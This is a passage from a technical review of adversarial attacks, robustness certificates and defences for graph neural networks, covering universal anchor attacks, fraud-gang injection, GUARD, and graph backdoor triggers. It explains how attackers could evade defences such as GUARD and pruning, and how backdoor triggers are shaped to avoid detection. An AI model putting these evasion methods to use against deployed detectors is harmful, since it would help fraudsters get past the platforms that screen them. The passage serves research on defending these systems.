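The largest gangs may succeed because they are large or because they can add 50 times as many nodes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Allowing each gang a fixed number of new nodes per member would be a better test. The budgets are also generous. On the fake news graph, the average attack could add 52 nodes and 2,356 links for a gang of about 12 articles, although this graph is very dense, with an average article already having 469 links.

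The experiments also test whether features or links matter more. Against CARE-GNN on fake news, MonTi reaches 88.78% in a separate run. It reaches 79.64% with random links and 78.18% with features copied from random existing nodes, so neither is decisive. Against GAGA, random links lower the rate only from 43.70% to 39.33%, but copied features lower it to 25.70%, not far above the rate with no attack. GUAP's tests suggested that links matter more, but GUAP never optimised its features.

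Cluster Attack, one of the older methods in the comparison, groups victims into clusters by how they can be fooled and assigns new nodes to each cluster. This is a compromise between using one pattern for all victims and a separate pattern for each. It did poorly here, raising GAGA's error on fake news by less than half a point, but it wasn't designed for fraud detectors.

### A guarantee for one shared graph

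An attacker who has to fool many nodes in one graph must divide a budget of edits between them, so a defender can prove more about the nodes together than about each one separately. A robustness certificate is a proof that a node's label can't change under any alteration within a stated budget. Suppose three nodes are far apart, each needs two edits before its label changes, and the attacker can make two edits in total. Separate certificates can't guarantee any of the labels, because the attacker could put both edits into any one node. A collective certificate can prove that at least two of the three labels will stay the same, because the attacker has only enough edits to change one.

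Let $r_i(G')$ be 1 if node $i$ keeps its label in the altered graph $G'$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of graphs that the attacker can produce. For a set of nodes $T$,

$$\sum_{i\in T}\min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}} r_i(G')\ \le\ \min_{G'\in\mathcal{B}}\sum_{i\in T} r_i(G').$$

The left side is the count from separate certificates, which allow the attacker to choose a different graph for each node. A collective certificate bounds the right side, where the attacker must use one graph for all nodes. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

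Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, introduced the first certificate of this kind. They start from separate certificates, which give each node $i$ a number $p_i$, the smallest number of edits for which its label is no longer guaranteed. They then use locality. A two-layer GNN reads only the nodes within two steps of $i$, so an edit counts against $i$ only if it falls in that region, $R_i$. If $b_m$ is the number of edits at node $m$, $t_i$ is 1 when node $i$ loses its guarantee, and $r$ is the total budget, the worst attack is the solution of

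$$\max\sum_{i\in T} t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in R_i} b_m\ge p_i\,t_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r.$$

The remaining nodes are safe. In the example, the three regions don't overlap, so two edits can satisfy only one of the three conditions. If all three nodes shared a neighbour, two edits there would count toward all three conditions, and the collective certificate would guarantee nothing either.

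Solving this exactly takes too long on a large graph because the unknowns are whole numbers. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, which turns the problem into a linear programme that is quick to solve. Fractions give the attacker options that don't exist in reality, such as half an edit, so the result can understate the number of safe nodes but never overstate it.

On Citeseer, the average number of feature deletions that the certificate can tolerate rises from 7.18 to 351.73 for a smoothed GCN, which labels many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. The average weights each budget by the share of nodes still guaranteed at that budget. The solution takes 0.29 seconds to compute.

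The increase is large partly because the two numbers measure different guarantees for the same model. The collective certificate shows only that an attacker can't change the labels of all the nodes at once. It doesn't make any single node harder to attack. The budget of 352 deletions for the whole graph is about one for every six of its 2,110 nodes, and an attacker who used all of them around one node could still change its label.

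Schuchardt and colleagues can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls. Every changed link must then have at least one end in a set of nodes that the attacker chooses, which is very close to a set of anchors. They tested this on Cora-ML with up to 16 link deletions per node. Beyond a certain point, a larger total budget didn't further reduce the number of guaranteed labels, because the attacker had no links left to delete at the controlled nodes.

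But GUA mostly adds links on sparse graphs, and the collective certificate is no better than separate ones when an attacker can add a link between any two nodes. Such an attacker can bring any node within two steps of any other, so each region $R_i$ has to include the whole graph, and every edit counts against every node.

### Guarantees against added nodes

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) handles added links by allowing them only from nodes that the attacker adds. The attacker can add $\rho$ nodes with any features and at most $\tau$ links each, while the original links stay as they are. The optimisation treats every possible new link as an unknown instead of fixing each node's region in advance.

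Their model also takes a vote over random copies of the graph. Each copy loses every link with probability $p_e$ and every node with probability $p_n$, so features cross one link with probability $q=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. If a victim has $a$ direct links to added nodes and $b$ two-step paths from them, the chance that anything from an added node reaches it is at most

$$1-(1-q)^a\,(1-q^2)^b.$$

Lai and colleagues assume the worst case, in which any message from an added node changes the vote in that copy of the graph. The label is safe as long as the chance of such a message is less than half the gap between the vote shares of the two leading labels.

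With $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, $q$ is 0.02. Even if the vote is unanimous, 35 direct links are enough to remove a node's guarantee, since $1-0.98^{35}\approx0.51$. An attacker with 140 new nodes can point 35 of them at any victim, so separate certificates guarantee none of the 100 target nodes on Citeseer. But each new node can have only four links, so the attacker has 560 in total, enough for 16 victims at 35 links each. By this rough count, 84% of the targets stay safe, and the collective certificate guarantees 81.2%. The 140 nodes are 6.6% of the graph, although the paper's abstract gives 5%.

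The exact problem is harder than the one for deletions. A message can travel through two added nodes in a row, so the number of two-step paths includes products of two unknown links. Lai and colleagues replace each product $xz$, where $x$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ lies between 0 and $u$, with a new unknown $w$ that satisfies

$$0\le w\le ux,\qquad w\le z,\qquad w\ge ux+z-u.$$

If $x$ is 0, these conditions force $w$ to be 0, and if $x$ is 1, they force $w$ to equal $z$. Letting $x$ take fractional values then gives a linear programme. As before, this can only help the imaginary attacker, so the guarantee remains valid. The paper's better version first adds up each new node's links to other new nodes, which leaves far fewer products to replace. It takes about a minute and guarantees 81.2% of the nodes, compared with 73.0% for a standard version.

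The relaxation, which allows fractional values, weakens the collective certificate at small budgets. On Cora-ML with $p_e=p_n=0.9$, separate certificates guarantee all 100 target nodes against 100 added nodes, while the collective certificate guarantees 90%. With 120 added nodes, the separate certificates guarantee none, while the collective one still guarantees 88%. An exact collective certificate could never do worse than separate ones, so the shortfall at 100 added nodes comes from the relaxation. A defender can compute both and use the higher number.

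The guarantee also depends on a model that hardly uses the graph. At $q=0.02$, a neighbour's features reach a node in only one copy out of 50. Lai and colleagues exclude settings in which the model is less accurate than one that ignores links, but a model can meet this condition without gaining any accuracy from the links.

### Matching the guarantee to the attack

A collective certificate covers an attacker who must use one altered graph to attack all the nodes. It doesn't cover GUA as tested. In the three-node example, an attacker could make two edits, wait for the model to label the first node, undo the edits, and then do the same for the other two nodes. All three labels would change, with never more than two edits in place at once. Only the separate certificates apply here, and they don't guarantee that any of the three labels will stay the same.

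| Attack | Altered graphs | Guarantee that applies | Budget it must cover on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA's anchors, one victim after another | One per victim | A separate certificate for each victim | About 8 link changes |
| The same anchors, 1,000 victims together | One | A collective certificate | About 7,900 link changes |
| Meta-Self | One | A collective certificate | 53 link changes |

Certifying robustness against a fraud gang also requires a collective certificate. The set $T$ contains the gang's members, and the budget is the total number of new nodes and links across the gang.

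Separate certificates are valid against a universal attack but stricter than they need to be. They allow for a different edit at every node, while GUA is tied to one pattern $p$. A certificate for the worst single pattern would have to find

$$\min_{p}\sum_{i\in T} r_i\bigl(g(A,i,p)\bigr),$$

which is never smaller than the number of nodes with separate certificates. Neither of the two certificate papers computes this. Their published budgets also miss GUAP, because its patch nodes can have almost 400 links each, far more than the limits of four and six in the tests by Lai and colleagues.

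Which of these guarantees a platform needs depends on whether an attacker can undo a link. A payment stays in a bank's records, so a fraudster's links to honest accounts build up in one graph, and the budget has to cover all of them. On a social network that labels accounts one at a time, an attacker can end a friendship as soon as the platform has checked the victim's account, then use the same anchors on the next account. The attacker therefore gets a fresh budget for each account.

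## Does reuse make the attack easier to stop?

GUA connects every victim to the same eight or so anchors, so a defender who identifies them once can protect all later victims. Two known victims might be enough to reveal the anchors. If two Cora papers each gained eight random neighbours, they would have about a 2% chance of sharing any, whereas two GUA victims share all eight. The defender would have to know which nodes were victims and, because the attacker can remove the links after each attack, keep a record of past links.

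Zang and colleagues left defences against GUA to future work. A defence called GUARD also uses a fixed anchor set, but its designers tested it only against attacks that run a new search for each target node.

### How many anchors the defender has to find

When Zang's group removed anchors at random from sets of eight, GUA's success rate fell slowly at first, then faster towards zero. It was still "quite high" with half the anchors gone. As a rough comparison, GUA's own sets of about four anchors changed roughly three-quarters of Cora's labels.

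In a plain average, the anchors' share at an average Cora node falls in a similar way:

| Anchors left | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors' share | 62% | 59% | 55% | 51% | 45% | 38% | 29% | 17% |

Removing the first anchor lowers the share by only three points, while removing the last lowers it by 17. Zang and colleagues conclude that no anchor is redundant, because every removal reduces success. But a defender who finds four of the eight anchors has probably stopped only a small part of the attack.

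If a detector finds each of the eight anchors independently with a probability of 80%, it misses at most one only half the time. If the probability is 90%, it misses at most one 81% of the time.

### One defensive patch for every node

In *GUARD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapt GUA's method for defence. They compute one list of suspicious nodes, which they also call anchors, and cut any links between those nodes and the node the model is about to label. Their tests include SGA, an attack from earlier work led by Jintang Li.

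The idea came from counting which nodes attacks choose. Li's group ran three gradient attacks, SGA, FGA and IG-FGSM, on many victims in Cora and Pubmed. The 50 most popular nodes accounted for nearly 90% of the choices on Cora and 80% on Pubmed, and most of the popular nodes had at most two links. So attacks that search separately for each victim still reuse nodes, even though nothing requires them to.

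This seems to conflict with Zang's finding that FGA changed links to 1,406 different nodes on Cora. The likely explanation is that Zang's figure includes deletions, which involve the victim's neighbours, while Li's group counted only nodes that gained a link to the victim.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a one-layer GCN. Let $\mathcal{W}=XW$ hold the class scores that each node gets from its own features, and let $Z_u$ be the model's probabilities for victim $u$, whose label is $y_u$. Among nodes not yet linked to $u$, the best one for a gradient attack to add is the node $v$ with the largest value of

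$$\frac{\sum_c Z_{u,c}\,\mathcal{W}_{v,c}-\mathcal{W}_{v,y_u}}{\sqrt{d_v}},$$

where $d_v$ is the number of links at $v$. The numerator is large when $v$'s features favour other labels over the victim's. The denominator favours nodes with few links. The victim enters only through its label and probabilities, so the same few nodes come out on top for many victims.

GUARD replaces the weighted sum with the node's highest class score, then averages over a set of labelled nodes $V_{sub}$:

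$$I(v)=\frac{1}{d_v^{\alpha}}\left(\max_c\mathcal{W}_{v,c}-\frac{1}{|V_{sub}|}\sum_{s\in V_{sub}}\mathcal{W}_{v,y_s}\right).$$

The defender then takes these steps:

1. Train a linear GCN to get the weights $W$.
2. Compute $I(v)$ for every node.
3. Put the $k$ nodes with the highest scores on the list.
4. Before labelling a node, remove its links to any node on the list.

The derivation gives $\alpha=0.5$, but Li and colleagues use $\alpha=2$ because it worked best in their tests. They set $k$ to 200 on Cora, which is 8% of its nodes. Once the linear GCN is trained, computing the list takes 2 milliseconds on Cora and about 0.3 seconds on Arxiv.

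The five-node row 1–2–3–4–5 shows what can go right and wrong. If all five labels are known and $k=2$, GUARD lists nodes 1 and 5, while the attacker's anchors are nodes 4 and 5:

| Victim | Label after the attack | Links that GUARD then cuts | Scores (A, B) | Label with GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | B (wrong) | 1–5 | 0.53, 0.46 | A (correct) |
| Node 2 | B (wrong) | 2–1 and 2–5 | 0.31, 0.67 | B (wrong) |
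| Node 3 | B (correct) | 3–5 | 0.51, 0.42 | A (wrong) |

Finding one of the two anchors is enough to save node 1. Node 2 loses a genuine link and keeps its wrong label. The attack had failed on node 3, but it deleted the link 3–4, which GUARD can't restore. GUARD also cuts the new link 3–5, leaving node 3 with only a topic-A neighbour. The example exaggerates the harm because the list covers 40% of the graph.

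### GUARD's results

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 victims in each graph and allowed as many link changes as the victim had links. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora with no defence, with GUARD, and with two simpler lists of the same length:

| Attack | No defence | GUARD | Random nodes | Nodes with the fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SGA | 13.8% | 81.7% | 15.3% | 38.7% |
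| FGA | 11.9% | 75.5% | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| IG-FGSM | 15.2% | 64.8% | 16.1% | 29.5% |
| RBCD | 10.7% | 71.3% | 14.5% | 35.2% |
| Nettack | 7.9% | 56.4% | 10.9% | 22.6% |

GUARD almost cancels the effect of SGA, which ranks links by the gradients of a linear GCN, much as GUARD's score does. GUARD helps least against Nettack, which computes the exact effect of each change. Results are similar on larger graphs, where GUARD raises accuracy under SGA from 4.0% to 77.6% on Pubmed, from 0.5% to 62.3% on Arxiv and from 3.1% to 89.8% on Reddit.

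GUARD lowers the GCN's clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on each of the four graphs. Most nodes in a sparse graph have no links to the listed nodes, so GUARD usually has nothing to cut. Even a random list doesn't lower clean accuracy on Cora, so GUARD's result there is little evidence of how well it chooses nodes.

All five attacks are instance-specific. The "universal" in GUARD's full name, Graph Universal Adversarial Defense, refers to the patch, which is the same for every node. Li and colleagues cite GUA but don't test it.

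### Whether GUARD would catch a universal attack

GUARD would stop GUA only if its list included most of GUA's anchors. This is plausible because both methods use a GCN's gradients and favour strong examples of a class. But if the overlap were random, the list would contain fewer than one of the eight anchors on average. Researchers could check by running GUA on Cora and counting how many of its anchors are among GUARD's 200 nodes.

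Pol.Blogs would be harder to protect because flipping links there often deletes them, and because ordinary blogs have so many neighbours that cutting suspicious links could do more damage.

GUARD would almost certainly miss GUAP's patch. GUARD's list can't include the patch nodes if it is computed before they join the graph. A list computed afterward would rank them near the bottom, because they have almost no features and many links. With $\alpha=2$, a node with 50 links scores 1/625 as much as an otherwise identical node with two.

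GUARD could list TUA's fake nodes without protecting anyone, because those nodes don't link directly to the victim. It would have to list the anchors that connect them to the victim.

### Other defences against a fixed set

*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) sorts defences into preprocessing, robust aggregation and adversarial training.

**Pruning dissimilar links** is a form of preprocessing. It should work better against a fixed anchor than against a neighbour chosen for one victim, because a fixed anchor has to resemble every victim. Suppose $m$ victims have no features in common, and measure similarity by the cosine between feature vectors. The squares of an anchor's similarities to the $m$ victims can't add up to more than one, so its similarity to at least one victim is no higher than

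$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

For seven victims, the limit is 0.38. A strict filter would therefore cut some of the anchor's links, but it would also cut genuine links between dissimilar papers. A lenient filter might cut very few. Li and colleagues used a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.01 for the pruning method in their comparison. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. At that threshold, the filter keeps a link if the papers share one word and contain no more than 100 distinct words in total. GUAP's patch nodes have so few words that their links would often fall below even this threshold.

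**Robust aggregation** replaces the average over neighbours with something less sensitive to outliers, such as a median. A median can resist a minority of bad neighbours, but eight anchors outnumber an average Cora paper and its four or so neighbours. If all the anchors shift the median in the same direction, the victim and its original neighbours outnumber them only when the victim has at least eight links of its own.

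GUAP has low success rates on FastGCN and AS-GCN, which both sample neighbours. Sampling may be a weaker defence than these results suggest, because random sampling drops genuine neighbours as often as anchors.

**Adversarial training** shows the model perturbed examples during training so that it learns to label them correctly. Against reused anchors, the defender could solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_p\ \sum_{i\in V_L}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(g(A,i,p),X)_i,\ y_i\bigr),$$

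where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\theta$ contains the model's weights. The inner search looks for one pattern $p$ for all training nodes, which could make it cheaper than a separate search for each node. But the model might simply learn to ignore those particular anchors, so the defender would need to keep finding new ones as training continues.

In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead perturb the numbers inside every layer of the model during training. They show that changes to links, features or weights all change these numbers, so perturbing the numbers directly can stand in for all three. This kind of training usually assumes small perturbations, but GUA's perturbations are large relative to a typical Cora node's neighbourhood.

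A certificate's proof applies to both reused and new perturbations. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends such proofs to combined changes in links, nodes and features.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into types and attacked seven of the most popular. Earlier tests had mostly reused perturbations computed on an undefended GCN. When the team designed attacks for each defence, measured robustness fell by 40% on average. Many of the defended models did worse than an undefended GCN.

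Pruning links by Jaccard similarity took about half an hour to break, since an attacker can limit the search to links that pass the filter. SVD-GCN took three days to break. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, which removes most of the links that Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated which new links would survive this step and searched among those. Changing 2% of the links then lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%.

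The same caution applies to GUARD's results. In Li's tests on Cora, the SVD defence kept a GCN's accuracy at 77.5% under IG-FGSM and 65.2% under Nettack, both higher than with GUARD. None of those attacks took the defence into account, and Li's group didn't test an attacker who knew about GUARD.

Such an attacker could estimate GUARD's list with a surrogate and run GUA with $p_v=0$ for every node on it. Plenty of candidates would remain, because nearly 900 papers in Li's version of Cora (about 36%) have at most two links, and the list covers only 200. Papers with more links are also usable, because GUARD's score falls much faster with degree than a paper's real influence does. If two anchors are equally strong but one has a single link and the other has five, the second has about 65% of the first one's weight in a GCN once linked to the victim, but only 4% of its GUARD score. Twelve anchors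 with five links each would have about the same total weight as eight with one.

Reuse has a drawback for an attacker when the defence changes. In 15 of the 16 comparisons by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for it, and they think one perturbation is unlikely to get past every defence. If a platform switches defences, an attacker who relies on fixed anchors may have to take over new accounts as well as redo the calculation.

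### Rotating the anchors

An attacker can also change anchors before the defender recognises them. This doesn't require a new search, since randomly chosen papers from a single class work fairly well as anchors on Cora.

But each new set requires eight more nodes. If the anchor class makes up about 13% of Cora, as it did in GUA's test set, it has about 340 papers, enough for 43 non-overlapping sets. If the defender blocked each set after ten victims, the attacker would run out of new sets after about 430 victims and would have to switch to another class. By then, most of the advantage of controlling only a few nodes would be gone.

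### Fixed and generated backdoor triggers

Backdoor attacks have already moved from a fixed pattern to patterns made for each node. The attacker poisons the training graph by attaching a small group of nodes, called a trigger, to some training nodes and giving those training nodes the target label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. After training, the attacker attaches a trigger to any victim node to make the model predict the target label.

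The first such attack on graphs, SBA, used the same randomly generated trigger everywhere. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), SBA was designed to make models mislabel whole graphs, and later researchers adapted it to single nodes. Its successor, GTA, trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each node.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, tested both against pruning. (This is a different group from the one behind TUA.) They poisoned 2,400 nodes of Arxiv and removed the 10% of links whose ends had the least similar features. In a stricter version, they also discarded the labels of the nodes at the ends of those links. These are the success rates against GraphSAGE:

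| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Pruning | Pruning and discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, version 1 | Fixed | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA, version 2 | Fixed | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | Made for each node | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

Pruning stopped GTA more completely than it stopped the fixed triggers, so making a new trigger for each node didn't by itself help the attacker avoid the defence. Pruning also lowered accuracy on an unattacked graph from 65.5% to 62.2%, which is more than the "negligible" effect Dai and colleagues describe.

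Avoiding detection doesn't seem to have motivated the change from SBA to GTA. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) says that GTA's generator was optimised only for attack success, which often made its triggers easier to detect. With only 80 poisoned nodes on Arxiv, GTA succeeded 37.4% of the time, while both versions of SBA stayed below 0.1%.

Detection did motivate the next step. The attack by Dai and colleagues, UGBA, also makes a trigger for each node, but it requires every link in the trigger, and the link to the victim, to join nodes with similar features:

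$$\min_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{E}_i}\mathrm{sim}(u,v)\ge T.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_i$ contains those links for node $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $T$ is a threshold. With 160 poisoned nodes on Arxiv, UGBA succeeded 96.6% of the time without a defence and 93.1% with pruning, averaged over three types of GNN. Under the same conditions, pruning reduced GTA's success rate from 75.0% to almost zero.

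A fixed trigger could hardly meet UGBA's similarity requirement at a high threshold. By the same limit as for anchors, a single node can have a similarity of at least 0.6 to no more than two victims that share no features with each other. Pruning catches dissimilar links with or without reuse, so reuse helps the defender here only indirectly, because an attacker who wants similar links to very different victims has to give up the fixed pattern.

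### Recent backdoor defences

Two defences from 2026 look for effects common to many kinds of trigger. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) compares each node's features with the average of its neighbours' features. "Universal" here means that the defence covers both added nodes and altered features.

On Arxiv, the average similarity between a node and its neighbours is 0.83 for clean nodes, −0.10 for GTA's trigger nodes and 0.80 for UGBA's. UGBA's triggers are therefore much harder to pick out by this measure than GTA's, although the nodes they are attached to still have a lower average of 0.71. Pan and Chen also show that a defence can work much better against one kind of attack than another. RIGBD, which looks for predictions that change when links are dropped, keeps the success rate of added triggers below 15%, but SPEAR, an attack that changes only features, still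 succeeds more than 60% of the time.

A trigger must influence its victim, and an attacker can achieve this with many weak trigger nodes or a few strong ones. PRAETORIAN, the defence proposed in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), checks for both. It hides a node's features and measures how well a second model can reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes, which tends to be easier inside a trigger. It also measures how much hiding the features changes the predictions for the node's neighbours.

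In tests that included SBA's fixed trigger, GTA and UGBA, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate to 0.55% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.62%. Under other defences, attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or at least 35% according to its introduction. Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to PRAETORIAN. To succeed at least 80% of the time, they had to add so many trigger nodes that clean accuracy fell by at least 10%. When they kept clean accuracy close to normal, they succeeded at most 18.1% of the time.

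Neither defence would carry over directly to GUA. Both search a poisoned training graph, but GUA attacks a model after training, and its anchors are ordinary nodes until the attack begins. Even then, measuring the influence of one node at a time might not reveal them. In a plain average at a typical Cora victim, each of the eight anchors supplies about 8% of the signal, the same share as each original neighbour.
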